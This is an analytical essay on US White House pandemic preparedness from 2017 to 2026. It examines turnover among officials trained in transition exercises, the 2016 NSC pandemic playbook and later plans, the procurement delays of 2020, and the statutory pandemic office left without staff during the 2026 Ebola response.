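*r*^3.2 = 8/30, so *r* = (8/30)^(1/3.2) ≈ 0.66.

About a third of the group leaves each year, and half has gone after roughly 20 months.

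Suppose an office sends three people to an exercise and hopes that at least one will still be there 3.2 years later. If they leave independently of one another, the chance that all three have gone is (22/30)³, or about 39 percent, so the office has a 61 percent chance of keeping at least one. To raise that chance to 95 percent, it would have to send ten people.

If a plan needs two particular people, one who knows how it works and another who has the authority to start it, the chance that both remain is (8/30)², or about 7 percent, compared with about 27 percent for a plan that needs only one.

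These figures are based on the assumption that people leave independently, but departures are often linked. A new national security adviser may dismiss several people in the same month, and closing an office can remove everyone in it on the same day. In spring 2018, Ziemer left the White House soon after his two superiors. Tenpas also assumes that a new adviser brings a new deputy.

Suppose the three trained people work in one office, and there is an even chance that someone will close it and dismiss them all before the emergency. For each person still to have a 27 percent chance of remaining overall, the chance must be about 53 percent if the office survives. The chance of keeping at least one of the three is then

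0.5 × (1 − 0.47³) ≈ 0.45.

With the risk of closure, the chance that at least one of the three people stays falls from 61 to 45 percent, although no individual is more likely to leave than before. If the three always stay or leave together, the chance falls to 27 percent, and training the second and third person adds no protection. Sharing an office helps the plan that needs both of two people, but only raises its chance from 7 to 14 percent, which is still poor. An administration that wants someone to remember an exercise should therefore train people in several offices.

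The 66 percent departure rate comes from one group in one unusually unstable administration, and cabinet secretaries and press aides leave at different rates. Closing an office has the same effect whatever the exact rate.

### Whether three hours could have helped

Even if all thirty had stayed, they might have been no better prepared. The pandemic was one of several scenarios that afternoon, and Tenpas concedes that its details would have been hard to recall three years later. Longer exercises have also achieved little. Brookings' *Building an agile government for an era of megachange* notes that officials ignored or never carried out many recommendations from an exercise before Hurricane Katrina, and that much the same happened after two biosecurity war games, Dark Winter in 2001 and Atlantic Storm in 2005. It also says that the 2017 exercise had little effect on readiness, but it relies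 on Tenpas for this, so it should not count as a second finding.

Matthew Pottinger's conduct also weakens the case that the exercise was important. He is not on the list of participants, yet he was responsible for the NSC's daily meetings on the virus in January 2020. The president-elect is not on the list either. Some of the most important delays of 2020 were his decisions, and keeping more of his 2017 staff might not have changed them.

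But the exercise was meant to teach people what the government already had and which officials were responsible for it, the kind of knowledge the night supervisor lacked in the hospital example. This is a more modest goal than teaching them to manage a pandemic, and an afternoon is long enough for it.

Such knowledge goes out of date when the government reorganizes. By 2020, John Bolton had downgraded the post that Monaco held when she chaired the exercise, and the pandemic directorate no longer existed. Even participants who remembered the exercise perfectly would have remembered an outdated structure. The lesson needed repeating after the changes of 2018, for old participants as well as new appointees. The government did rehearse an influenza pandemic in 2019, in an exercise called Crimson Contagion.

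Bossert probably gained the most from the exercise, because he helped to run it. He impressed Monaco with how seriously he took the threat, and he later argued for keeping the pandemic directorate. He may have held these views already, since he had served in the Bush administration. His departure in April 2018 probably hurt pandemic preparedness more than any other participant's.

Tenpas also makes a broader argument, which does not depend on what anyone remembered from the exercise. She argues that frequent turnover deprives a White House of experience and of relationships with departments and governors, and she partly blames it for confused messages, scarce tests and a coronavirus task force that changed its membership at least three times. Her explanation is plausible for the task force and for the confusion governors complained of, but less convincing for the tests, because the first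 failure occurred in a CDC laboratory. Her figures compare how long officials stayed under three presidents and do not measure how well their staffs handled an outbreak. A better test of the exercise would compare what the eight remaining participants did in early 2020 with what colleagues who had missed it did.

### The exercise of January 15, 2025

Trump's second incoming team had a similar exercise five days before his inauguration. Liz Sherwood-Randall, Biden's homeland security adviser, chaired it in the White House Situation Room. It lasted two hours and covered terrorist attacks and pathogens such as avian flu, according to the White House (2025), which described it as required by statute. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that an attacker had killed 14 people in New Orleans two weeks before the exercise, and that an avian flu outbreak had caused one death in the United States.

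The White House named 17 incoming participants. By November 10, 2026, at least ten still held the posts for which Trump had chosen them:

- Pete Hegseth (defense)
- Marco Rubio (state)
- Scott Bessent (treasury)
- Sean Duffy (transportation)
- Douglas Collins (veterans affairs)
- Chris Wright (energy)
- Howard Lutnick (commerce)
- Linda McMahon (education)
- Scott Turner (housing)
- Lee Zeldin (environmental protection)

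Four others had left their posts. AFP's *Two years in, women leaving top roles in Trump administration* (2026) reports that Trump removed Mike Waltz as national security adviser in May 2025 and describes him as the only man removed from a top role. Trump fired Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, in March 2026. Labor Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer resigned that April and Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, resigned in May, according to Wilburn (2026), *White House denies female Cabinet members are taking the fall*. *Trump Cabinet Firings* (Henderson, 2026) includes none of the ten among its cabinet departures.

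It is unclear from these accounts whether the other three participants, Waltz's deputy Alex Wong, deputy health secretary Jim O'Neill and economic adviser Kevin Hassett, kept their posts. The total is therefore between 10 and 13 of 17.

Tenpas used a looser rule that counted anyone still working for the president, which would include Waltz because Trump made him ambassador to the United Nations. Under that rule, 11 to 14 of the 17 remained after about 1.8 years. That is a yearly retention of roughly 79 to 90 percent, well above the 66 percent for the 2017 group. The gap may narrow as the term goes on. At least six senior State Department officials left between mid-October and early December 2026, though Rubio stayed, according to the Associated Press' *State Department sees high-level departures before Democrats take control of Congress* (2026).

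The departures included officials in the jobs closest to the terrorism scenario, which the overall rate doesn't show. Noem had been in charge of homeland security, Waltz of the NSC staff and Gabbard of intelligence. Turnover was also high below the cabinet. The Partnership for Public Service counted 27 Senate-confirmed officials who left cabinet departments in the first 18 months of Trump's second term, compared with 11 in the same part of his first (NBC Palm Springs, *Trump's Second-Term Administration Sees Record Turnover Among Senate-Confirmed Officials, Report Finds*, 2026). One of the 27 was Susan Monarez, the director of CDC. Replacements were slow to arrive because Trump was sending the Senate a historically low number of nominations, according to *Trump appointees confirmed by the Senate are exiting their jobs* (Newhouse, 2026).

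From the start, the 2025 group included few officials who would handle a pandemic. Price attended the 2017 exercise as the nominee for health secretary, but the only incoming health official on the 2025 list was O'Neill, a nominee for deputy secretary. The list also includes no incoming homeland security adviser. Bossert had helped Monaco run the 2017 exercise in that role.

Biden's staff had held a separate exercise in November 2024 to prepare senior career officials to support the new administration. One week after the January exercise, however, the new White House dismissed the NSC detailees whose loss Curlee describes.

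Some officials who remembered the first exercise returned with the president. McMahon attended both exercises, in 2017 as the nominee to lead the Small Business Administration. Stephen Miller, another 2017 participant, became White House chief of staff after the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Business Today's *Trump's post midterm White House shake up* (2026). He replaced Susie Wiles, who is not on the 2025 list.

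## The 2016 pandemic playbook and the plans in force in early 2020

Obama's White House left its successors an office, some trained officials and a written plan for the first weeks of an epidemic. The plan, the National Security Council's *Playbook for Early Response to High-Consequence Emerging Infectious Disease Threats* (2016), has 69 pages and is marked "Not for Public Distribution". Politico published it in March 2020 and reported that the Trump administration had not followed it. Officials replied that newer plans had replaced it. If they were right, the government had not lost a plan it still needed.

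### How the playbook worked

The playbook is a set of checklists for White House staff. It draws on the 2014 Ebola epidemic, and one contributor said the aim was to prevent "piecemeal thinking" in the next outbreak, according to KFF Health News' *NSC's Pandemic Handbook Listed Out Step-By-Step Instructions For The White House* (2020). For each stage of an outbreak, the playbook lists questions to ask, the departments that should know the answers, and the decisions to make. For most decisions, it also names who should make them: a department, an interagency committee, the deputies, the principals or the president.

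Half of the playbook covers outbreaks still abroad, and the other half covers outbreaks inside the United States. Each phase has conditions that start it, so staff can compare the domestic half with the events of 2020.

| Phase | What starts it | When COVID-19 met the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1b, elevated threat | One human case of a pathogen with pandemic potential, anywhere in the world | By December 30, 2019 |
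| 1c, credible threat | Several confirmed human cases anywhere | Early January 2020 |
| 2a, start of the response | Efficient person-to-person spread of a new virus anywhere, or a declared public health emergency | January 31, 2020, at the latest |
| 2b, wider response | More cases than a state can handle, or a state's request for help | March 2020 |

January 31 is the day Health Secretary Alex Azar declared a public health emergency.

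The playbook also fitted COVID-19 reasonably well. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's majority staff criticized federal pandemic planning from 2005 to 2019 for concentrating on influenza, but the playbook put coronaviruses in the same top tier as new influenza strains. It also noted that one of them, MERS, had no vaccine or drug.

The playbook's checklists told officials which questions to ask, but staff could complete them conscientiously and still do too little. A worked example set in March 2014 rates the Ebola outbreak in West Africa and ends with a decision to monitor it, because experts were already there and officials expected to contain it quickly. The outbreak became the largest Ebola epidemic on record.

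### Protective equipment, phase by phase

While an outbreak is still abroad, staff using the playbook ask whether supply chains can cope with more patients. The playbook recommends estimating costs and deciding whether to ask Congress for money early on. In domestic phase 1c, officials look for funds and consider raising production. In phase 2a, an interagency committee and the deputies work with the departments of health, homeland security and labor to decide what equipment workers need, how to buy it and where to send it. In phase 2b, officials decide whether to draw on the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical supplies, and how to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers'.

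On this schedule, the deputies should have been discussing purchases by January 31. The government awarded its first large contracts 50 days later, on March 21. Axios' *Road not taken* (2020), published on March 26, likewise says buying should have begun at least two months earlier.

The playbook has a serious gap on protective equipment. Its appendix of yes-or-no questions about medical supplies covers whether to buy a drug if the stockpile has no suitable one, but if health workers lack protective equipment, the only question is whether the stockpile should release some to the states. In early 2020 that stockpile held less than 1 percent of the N95 respirators in CDC's lowest estimate of need. The decision to buy equipment appears only in the domestic checklist, in a long entry on workplace safety between public messaging and compliance with labor rules. Anyone who had rehearsed a respiratory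 pandemic with the appendix would probably have noticed the missing question, and an owner could have added it.

The playbook also lists how to allocate scarce supplies as a decision to be made, but it gives no rule for making it. A 2017 internal memorandum warned that the government had no plan for ranking competing requests. Senate investigators found that in March 2020 the stockpile divided its equipment among the states by population. New Jersey received less than 5 percent of the respirators it requested. Wyoming received more than ten times its request, and North Dakota received over 73,000 without requesting any. The stockpile began allocating by need on April 19, the day it shipped the last of the equipment it held for states.

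It is also unclear whether the playbook would have stopped the flights that carried donated equipment to China in February. The playbook says that sending stockpile supplies abroad early may keep a disease from reaching the United States. It leaves the choice to the health department, the principals and the president, who would at least have had to weigh sending supplies against needs at home.

### Who held the playbook after 2017

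The 2016 playbook was written with the expectation that the next president would reorganize the White House. Where it refers to the committees that Obama had set up by directive, it adds "or its successor" so that it would still make sense under a new structure.

Citing Politico, The Independent reports that the Trump administration received a briefing on the playbook in 2017 but never put it through the full approval process. The Week's *The White House ignored a literal 'pandemic playbook'* adds that Bossert was enthusiastic about its potential and that it belonged to the pandemic directorate. Although the administration had not re-adopted it, the playbook had an office and a senior supporter for about sixteen months, until Bossert left and the directorate was merged in spring 2018.

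Neither account mentions anyone taking over the playbook after the merger. The officials who called it outdated in March 2020 evidently knew of it by then, though they may have learned of it from Politico's questions. Whether the newer plans covered the same decisions matters more.

### The newer plans

Three documents fit the officials' description:

- The Biological Incident Annex of January 2017 belongs to a set of federal plans for responding to disasters.
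- The Pandemic Crisis Action Plan, or PanCAP, reached its second version in January 2018.
- The *National Biodefense Strategy*, which the Trump White House completed in 2018, covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks.

The officials had a good case for the domestic half of the playbook, because it was based on the annex and PanCAP. The departments kept and updated both, so the loss of the White House's copy did not remove the plan from the government. The strategy is a weaker substitute because it sets goals for the whole government but doesn't specify who should decide about respirators in a particular week.

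The playbook's half on outbreaks abroad had no obvious replacement among these documents, since the annex and PanCAP deal mainly with the response inside the United States. Some of its questions fit the situation in January 2020 well, such as whether the foreign government was sharing data and how many cases its doctors were missing. Matthew Pottinger's meetings at the NSC took up much the same questions that month, though his staff did not need the playbook to think of them.

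The government adapted PanCAP for COVID-19. A public records request to HHS, the Department of Health and Human Services, names a description of the response phases dated February 11, 2020, and a full response plan dated March 13. Slides that HHS later released cover many of the playbook's decisions, including distribution of the stockpile, use of the Defense Production Act, management of supply shortages and requests from abroad. They also use the playbook's label "Phase 1C".

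The slides differ from the playbook in timing. They call the disease COVID-19, a name the World Health Organization announced on February 11, so HHS must have written them after Azar's declaration of January 31. In the playbook, such a declaration starts phase 2a, when the deputies decide about buying equipment. HHS still placed the country in phase 1C, when containment was meant to give hospitals time to prepare. HHS may have changed the conditions for each phase. If it had not, it was following a plan with the same decisions as the playbook but reaching them later.

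### HSPD-5 and PPD-44

These plans could work only if officials knew who was in charge, and the law gave several answers. The Public Health Service Act puts the health secretary at the head of the medical response to a public health emergency. Under the Stafford Act, which governs federal disaster aid, presidents have delegated much of the response to FEMA. Two presidential directives add to the confusion:

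- **HSPD-5**, which George W. Bush issued in 2003, makes the homeland security secretary the principal federal official for managing domestic emergencies.
- **PPD-44**, which Obama issued on November 7, 2016, the day before the presidential election, covers emergencies without a Stafford Act declaration or clear legal roles. The president may name a lead agency, or the agencies may agree on one themselves. The government did not publish this directive.

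A pandemic can fall under all four. The playbook does not solve this problem, because it names HHS as the lead agency for the health response but puts HHS and the Department of Homeland Security jointly in charge of the national coordinating group for phase 1c.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had criticized the overlap between the two departments in 2007, 2009 and 2011. On December 12, 2017, deputies from across the government spent 90 minutes in the White House Situation Room rehearsing their response to a biological emergency. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, departments agreed to review both directives, remove the conflicts and clarify who does what. A memorandum to a senior White House budget official, dated four days before the meeting, had described an update as "imperative". Five years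 later nobody had revised either directive, though the budget office told the committee that the NSC was reviewing them.

The upheaval of 2018 probably does not fully explain this. Bossert left four months after the meeting, but Biden's NSC also did not revise the directives in its first 22 months, even though it had a pandemic directorate again from January 2021.

A likelier reason is that experienced officials disagree about which agency should lead. Craig Fugate, who ran FEMA under Obama, told the investigators that FEMA should support other agencies in a pandemic. Nicole Lurie, Obama's assistant health secretary for preparedness, wanted HHS to lead. Daniel Kaniewski, a deputy administrator of FEMA under Trump, thought that only FEMA could run a response across the whole government. Pete Gaynor, who led FEMA in 2020, thought the choice should depend on the size of the pandemic. Any clear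 revision would have moved authority from one department to another, and that is hard to settle in a deputies' meeting without the president's help.

### Crimson Contagion

In 2019 HHS led Crimson Contagion, an exercise in which federal and state officials responded to a fictional influenza pandemic that began in China. Such exercises were uncommon. In 2016 states had ranked pandemics among their five greatest threats, but in 2017 only 3 percent of FEMA's national exercises dealt with infectious disease or biological incidents.

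HHS finished its report on the exercise in January 2020. The exercise had shown that the United States could not manufacture enough protective equipment, needles and syringes for a pandemic. The Senate investigators say it predicted the shortages that followed, when China took control of its own production and other countries banned exports.

HHS had almost no time to build factories, but it could have reacted faster to warnings. On February 7, a State Department memorandum reported that a large manufacturer could make only 10 percent of its usual stock of surgical gowns and hazmat suits because its fabric came from Wuhan. A homeland security report of February 8 said that 96 percent of pharmacy owners and managers were short of surgical masks. But in mid-February HHS concluded internally that there were "no known immediate problems with medical supply chains". Between January and March,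 one American manufacturer repeatedly offered to increase production, and the government declined. When officials offered the company a one-year contract in May, it refused because the term was too short.

Robert Kadlec ran HHS's preparedness office from August 2017 to January 2021, and his principal deputy, Kevin Yeskey, served from April 2018 to May 2020. Both were in office for the exercise and the first months of the pandemic, and they were responsible for acting on the lesson. They still did not get the equipment in time, so turnover does not explain the failure.

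Lack of money was a large part of the difficulty. Congress had created a Public Health Emergency Fund in 1983 but had put no new money into it since 1999, and it had been virtually empty since 2012. A second fund, at CDC, held little. The White House budget office wrote in its request to Congress for emergency money that a lack of resources had not held back any agency, but numerous federal officials told the investigators that it had.

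### FEMA takes over

Between January and March 2020 the White House changed the leadership of the response several times. Vice President Mike Pence took over the coronavirus task force from Azar on February 26. Azar and the CDC director learned of the change shortly before the public did. On March 2 Azar put Kadlec in charge of HHS's part of the response, and Kadlec found out from a news report. The task force then removed him from its meetings.

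The response plan of March 13 confirmed HHS as the lead agency. Five days later Trump ordered Gaynor to take over, and FEMA became the lead the next day. The head of FEMA's national coordination center described a "surreal experience reorganizing the government in two hours". FEMA had never led the response to an infectious disease.

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's report states that federal pandemic planning did not account for FEMA taking the lead. This is slightly too strong, because the report itself quotes a line in the Biological Incident Annex that allows FEMA to lead in "complex incidents", and the playbook also allowed for another agency to lead in rare cases. But permission alone did not settle when the change should happen, who would move, or which decisions HHS would keep, and staff had to work much of this out in an afternoon.

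The change was probably right. FEMA has ten regional offices that work with the states in every large disaster, while HHS's regional offices were small and CDC had no regional presence. Officials reported that coordination eventually improved. The harm came from making the change while cases were rising fast and hospitals were already short of supplies. The review that the deputies agreed to in December 2017 could have set a threshold for the change two years earlier.

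### What an owner could have gained

If a senior director had held the playbook in January 2020 and pressed for each decision on schedule, the director would probably have asked about protective equipment on January 31, discovered the shortage and asked for money. Azar warned the budget office in early February, so the right people learned of the problem without the playbook. The administration then waited until February 24 to send its request to Congress.

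The government signed the first large contracts 26 days after that request. If the director had persuaded the White House to send the request to Congress on February 5, and everything afterwards had taken just as long, the government would have signed the contracts on March 2, about 19 days earlier, and deliveries would have begun in mid-April instead of May. But manufacturers were so short of materials that in May they delivered less than 2 percent of the 598 million respirators on order, or under 12 million. Hospitals would have received that number, roughly as many as the stockpile had held at the start, a few weeks sooner. The gain could have been larger, since earlier orders might have faced less competition for materials, but it would still have been small compared with the billions of respirators that CDC thought necessary.

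The playbook might have helped more with the decision to move beyond containment. It requires staff to ask, before recommending border screening, whether infected travelers show visible signs of illness and whether the affected region has too much travel to screen everyone from it. Pottinger's news about spread without symptoms was a strong reason to doubt that screening could keep the virus out. A director who brought that answer to the deputies would have had a written federal standard to cite, though the president would still have had to accept the answer.

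Lost ownership therefore explains only a modest part of the failure. It best explains the neglect of the playbook, and it may have delayed decisions by some weeks in February, when nobody was responsible for pressing for each one in turn. Thin funding did more than lost ownership to harm the supply of equipment, because the stockpile had gone without replacements since 2009, whether or not a pandemic directorate existed. Unclear authority did more to harm the management of the response, and that problem predated all the offices involved. The emphasis on influenza affected CDC's surveillance, which missed at least half of the early spread, more than it affected the playbook.

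Permanent agencies with clear duties also leave this kind of work undone. GAO's *COVID-19* (2024) counts its auditors' 428 pandemic recommendations to federal agencies, 220 of which were still open in April 2024. Many concern matters such as unemployment insurance and business loans, so the total is a poor measure of pandemic planning. But GAO's lessons for the next emergency include defining agencies' roles in advance and rehearsing their plans, much as its auditors had advised in 2009.

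## The pandemic office Congress created in 2022

John Bolton could merge the pandemic directorate in 2018 because it existed only by the president's choice. In December 2022 Congress tried to create a more durable office. The PREVENT Pandemics Act, part of a large spending law, established the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR). A national security adviser cannot abolish OPPR, and a president can do so only if Congress changes the law. Two and a half years after the act passed, OPPR still existed in law but had no staff.

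### What the law requires

According to CBS News' *Trump taps Gerald Parker to be new head of pandemic office*, the office was meant to make permanent the "czar" roles that earlier White Houses had improvised, such as Ron Klain's during the 2014 Ebola epidemic. Under the U.S. Code's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*, its director is the president's principal adviser on pandemics and a member of both the NSC and the Domestic Policy Council. The director can also convene the heads of departments, which a senior director on the NSC staff could not do.

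Several of the director's duties match problems from 2020:

| Problem in 2020 | Duty of the OPPR director |
|---|---|
| Agencies disagreed about who was in charge | Support the clarification of federal roles and responsibilities |
| The government did not act in time on the lessons of Crimson Contagion | Ensure that agencies carry out the findings of exercises as far as feasible |
| Hospitals ran short of protective equipment | Oversee coordination of the production, supply and distribution of medical products |
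| The government turned down a manufacturer's offers to produce more | Appoint an industry liaison within 10 days of the start of a response |

The law also gave the director until December 29, 2023 to review federal pandemic strategies for gaps. It required a report to the president and two congressional committees by June 29, 2024, and requires another every two years after that. Within its first year of operation, the office had to produce a five-year forecast of biological threats and make it public as far as practicable.

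### What it leaves to the president

The president appoints the director without the Senate's approval. The law sets no deadline for the appointment and does not name a stand-in for when the post is empty. The director may hire "not more than 25" employees, borrow staff from other agencies and use consultants, but the law sets no minimum staff size. The section that creates the office provides no money for it.

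The director also has limited power over departments. The director is supposed to give them "strategic direction", and the law authorizes departments to supply the information the director needs but does not require them to.

The health department already had an official with similar duties, the assistant secretary for preparedness and response. The post, which Robert Kadlec held in 2020, requires Senate confirmation. Under the U.S. Code, the assistant secretary provides "integrated policy coordination and strategic direction" before, during and after health emergencies. The pandemic office's director must avoid unnecessarily duplicating other agencies' work, but the law does not specify who prevails if the two officials disagree.

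Requiring Senate confirmation might not have kept OPPR's top post filled. In November 2026, KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* listed a principal deputy in the assistant secretary's office but no assistant secretary.

### From about 20 people to none

The Biden administration took more than seven months to open the office. Paul Friedrichs, a retired major general and physician, became its first director on August 7, 2023. He had been running the NSC's restored pandemic directorate, and his new office took over the work of the White House teams for COVID-19 and mpox, according to HS Today's *White House Stands Up Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*.

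Accounts of the office's size differ. In Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy* (August 2025), Nikki Romanik, Friedrichs' former deputy, says it had more than 20 experts. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* (July 2026) puts the peak at 15 employees in 2024. Political Wire's *White House Pandemic Office Loses Half Its Staff* (2025) quotes a TIME report that it had 18 staff just before Trump's second inauguration. Some of these counts may include borrowed staff and consultants, while others include only employees.

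All three point to a smaller staff. TIME expected more than half of the employees to leave by Inauguration Day. Romanik writes that the new administration inherited six people, which would mean two-thirds left at once if the office had 18 before.

| Date | Staff | Director |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15 to more than 20 | Friedrichs |
| Mid-January 2025 | 18 | Friedrichs |
| After the inauguration | 6 | None |
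| End of June 2025 | 0 | None |
| July 2026 | 1 | Sara Brenner |

Some of these departures were normal for a change of president. But the administration did not replace the people who left, and the remaining six were gone within about five months.

In early July 2026 the White House put Brenner in charge of the office. Brenner, a physician, had been second in command at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and then an adviser to Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The health department lent her to the White House, and NOTUS describes her as the office's only employee. SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026), a news digest, reports two employees. The second is probably Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist who returned to the White House that summer as director of bioresponse, but her post was on the NSC staff.

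Brenner may already have left OPPR. KFF still listed her as its director on November 18, 2026, but on November 30 the administration named her acting head of the FDA, according to CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally*. Her predecessor's resignation was due to take effect on December 4, according to BioSpace's *Sara Brenner to lead FDA again as Diamantas prepares to step down*. Kennedy's announcement also named a new deputy for drugs at the FDA, but it is unclear who, if anyone, will run the pandemic office. The law does not forbid one person from holding both jobs, though running the FDA would leave little time for the pandemic office.

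### Gerald Parker's job

Many accounts say OPPR had a director in the first half of 2025. That February, CBS News reported, citing two unnamed US officials, that Trump had chosen Gerald Parker to head it. Parker, a veterinarian and biosecurity expert, had worked in three federal departments. Ashish Jha, who had coordinated Biden's response to COVID-19, called him a very good choice. In July 2026, NOTUS still described Parker as the administration's appointee to lead the office.

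Parker probably never held that post. Romanik writes that the appointment "never came to fruition" and that Parker became the NSC's senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response. Romanik had left government and was criticizing the administration, but the news site STAT found the same. When Parker resigned in July 2025 after about six months, Talking Points Memo quoted STAT's summary, which said he had never been formally appointed head of OPPR. The confusion may have started when some of Trump's advisers proposed moving the office's work into the NSC, a proposal CBS News mentioned in February.

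Parker's job was the kind Congress had tried to replace. Like Timothy Ziemer's in 2018, it depended on the president's choice, and it came with none of the statute's duties or deadlines. Meanwhile, the OPPR director's seat on the NSC stayed empty for more than seventeen months.

According to Romanik, Parker and a small team left over from the Biden administration did the White House's work on pandemics and biodefense, and the team gradually shrank. Parker's resignation left the NSC directorate empty a month after OPPR lost its last employee. For about a year, until Brenner and Idowu arrived, the White House had no senior official whose main job was pandemic preparedness.

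### What became of the office's work

In January 2025 Biden's staff gave the incoming team a pandemic playbook of roughly 300 pages, more than four times the length of the 2016 playbook. Writing it had been a large part of OPPR's work. NOTUS reports that the playbook went to the NSC as OPPR was closing.

The playbook therefore had a clear new home only until July 2025, when Parker left. One former official told NOTUS that the administration had probably consulted it since then, but was unsure how closely anyone was following it. Former officials expected Brenner and Idowu to use it. Neither could have learned it on the job from OPPR's staff, the last of whom had left a year earlier. Idowu, however, had worked at the NSC before and had taken part in the 2014 Ebola response.

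The second report to Congress was due on June 29, 2026, a few days before Brenner's appointment. OPPR had no director and no staff to write it at the time, and it is unclear whether anyone else did. The law sets no penalty for missing the deadline and doesn't pass the duty to another official.

Romanik, a former deputy at the office, credits it with leading the domestic response to mpox, Marburg virus and bird flu. Romanik also says it mapped spending on drugs, vaccines and tests across the federal government, which helped direct research toward emerging threats. The work on bird flu had mixed results. The office had to coordinate the health agencies with the Department of Agriculture, which struggled to investigate and stop the spread on farms, according to CBS News. The virus was still spreading through poultry and dairy herds when Friedrichs left.

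A policy that Trump himself wanted is a better test of the missing coordination, because a lack of presidential interest can't explain its delay. In 2025 he signed an executive order halting "gain-of-function" research, which can make a pathogen more harmful to people, and gave the White House science office deadlines of 90, 120 and 180 days for new guidelines. By late July 2026 the guidelines had still not appeared. A former official blamed constant turnover at the NSC and the science office. Several others told NOTUS that OPPR had helped push such policies through under Biden. The rules are also hard to write because they have to separate dangerous experiments from ordinary virology, so staffing may not explain the whole delay.

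### Who coordinated the response to Ebola in 2026

Laboratories confirmed an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo on May 15, 2026. By July 25 it had caused 3,200 reported cases and 1,405 deaths, according to *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (Michaud and Kates, 2026). There was no approved vaccine or treatment for this species of the virus. OPPR had no staff for about the first seven weeks of the response.

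The State Department and CDC led the American effort. The State Department said it had activated an "interagency coordination cell" within 24 hours of the confirmation (South Asian Herald, *US Launches Emergency Response to Ebola Outbreak in Central Africa*, 2026). CDC ran its own response under an incident manager, Satish Pillai, who briefed reporters (CDC, *Update on Ebola Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*, 2026). Heidi Overton, a White House domestic policy official, announced the evacuation of an infected American and the first entry restrictions (Hernandez, *Trump says he is 'concerned' by Ebola 'breakout'*, 2026).

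Michaud and Kates found that no NSC-level office coordinated these efforts at first. They contrast this with earlier outbreaks, but also note that no one at the NSC was designated to lead the 2018–2020 response. Tim Morrison says his merged directorate coordinated that response. In July 2026, Michaud and Kates saw signs that the administration might name an Ebola coordinator. Brenner's arrival only partly filled the gap, since a White House spokesperson said her job was to "assist" with several outbreaks. In November, KFF still listed the separate post of US coordinator for global health security as vacant.

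The response nevertheless started quickly:

| | 2014–2015 | 2018–2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC activates its emergency center after the first confirmed cases | 110 days | 10 months | 2 days |
| Early US funding | $21 million in about six months | $98 million in about a year | $375 million pledged in two months |

The funding figures are not quite comparable, because pledged money has not yet been spent and the 2026 outbreak grew much faster than the 2018 to 2020 outbreak, which took 22 months to reach 3,470 cases. Even so, the figures are good evidence against the claim that the government could not react without OPPR.

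They don't tell us much about how well it could handle an outbreak at home, which was OPPR's main responsibility. The closest thing to a domestic test was the treatment of travelers. In earlier outbreaks the United States screened and monitored people arriving from affected countries, but in 2026 it barred even its own citizens if they had been in Congo within the previous 21 days. Authorities detained 13 Americans (14 by Reuters' count) who had crossed the land border from Canada, although CDC clinicians had found that none had a high-risk exposure, according to *CDC replaces 2 US Ebola response leaders* in Becker's Hospital Review. In 2014 Klain settled such questions between health and border agencies. The detentions may show that nobody was doing this in 2026, or only that the authorities were enforcing a stricter rule chosen by the White House.

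Late in July CDC, the lead health agency for the outbreak, replaced its incident manager, Pillai, and his deputy with Henry Walke, who already directed the agency's readiness office. The change came about eleven weeks after the first confirmed cases. A spokesperson said the two were taking time off after months of long days, while sources inside the agency said managers suspected a leak about the detained travelers. Overton also moved away from the response when Trump nominated her over the summer to lead the FDA, which Brenner later took over.

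### The administration's reasons and the critics' argument

During his 2024 campaign, Trump said he might close OPPR, calling it costly and ineffective. A staff of 25 costs little compared with the $1.4 billion that his own White House requested from Congress for Ebola in June 2026. His complaint about cost makes more sense as an objection to the stockpiles and vaccine programs that such an office would promote.

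The charge of ineffectiveness is better supported. OPPR could not give orders to departments or control their budgets, and it did not stop bird flu. The quick early response to Ebola in 2026 also suggests that experienced agencies can do a lot without it. But any office would have struggled to stop bird flu, and an administration that thought OPPR had too little influence could have given it more.

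By July 2026 the White House had a different explanation. Its spokesperson told NOTUS that the NSC, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council were handling pandemic work together, to cover domestic and global needs. This could work if one official had the final say, but otherwise it would resemble the divided White House response to Ebola before Klain's appointment in 2014.

Romanik argues that the administration was breaking the law by not maintaining the office. The argument is strongest on the vacant post of director. Under the law, the office "shall be headed by a Director", who "shall" lead a working group that meets regularly and report to Congress by fixed dates. Nobody could perform these duties while the post was empty, and moving the work to three councils does not fulfill them, because the law assigns them to the director.

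The argument is much weaker on staffing. The law lets the director hire people but doesn't require it, so an office with one employee can comply. The law also sets no deadline for appointing a director, so the White House could have said at any time in those seventeen months that it was still looking for one. No outsider has a right under the law to demand an appointment, so a lawsuit would probably have failed.

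The requirement to appoint an industry liaison raises a smaller but more definite problem. If the Ebola outbreak counts as a biological threat "that may pose a risk to national security", and if the response began on May 16 with the State Department's coordination cell, the director had to appoint a liaison by May 26, but there was no director. The White House could reply that an outbreak confined to Africa was not such a threat.

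American Oversight, a watchdog group, began investigating White House pandemic preparedness after Brenner's appointment. The most useful records it could obtain would be any report sent to Congress in 2026 and any document assigning the playbook to a named official.

### What the statute protected

The post still existed in law, with its NSC seat and job description, so when the White House wanted someone to lead the office in July 2026, it did not have to create a role or define its purpose. The advantage was modest, because a president can also set up an NSC directorate without Congress, as Biden did in 2021. Brenner's formal position is not entirely clear. The law calls for a director whom the president appoints, but the White House described her as on loan from the health department "to lead" the office.

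The law probably did more for people outside the White House. The two sides could argue for years over whether the pandemic directorate had been closed or merged in 2018. In 2025, Romanik could point to a legal duty and an empty post, and Congress could point to a report's due date. The office still stayed empty for a year, but the law made the vacancy much harder to describe as streamlining.

The statute did not protect the staff or what they knew. Brenner arrived about a year after the last of them had left, so no one was there to hand over the work. The statutory office did worse in this respect than the directorate Bolton merged, some of whose staff stayed on at the NSC.

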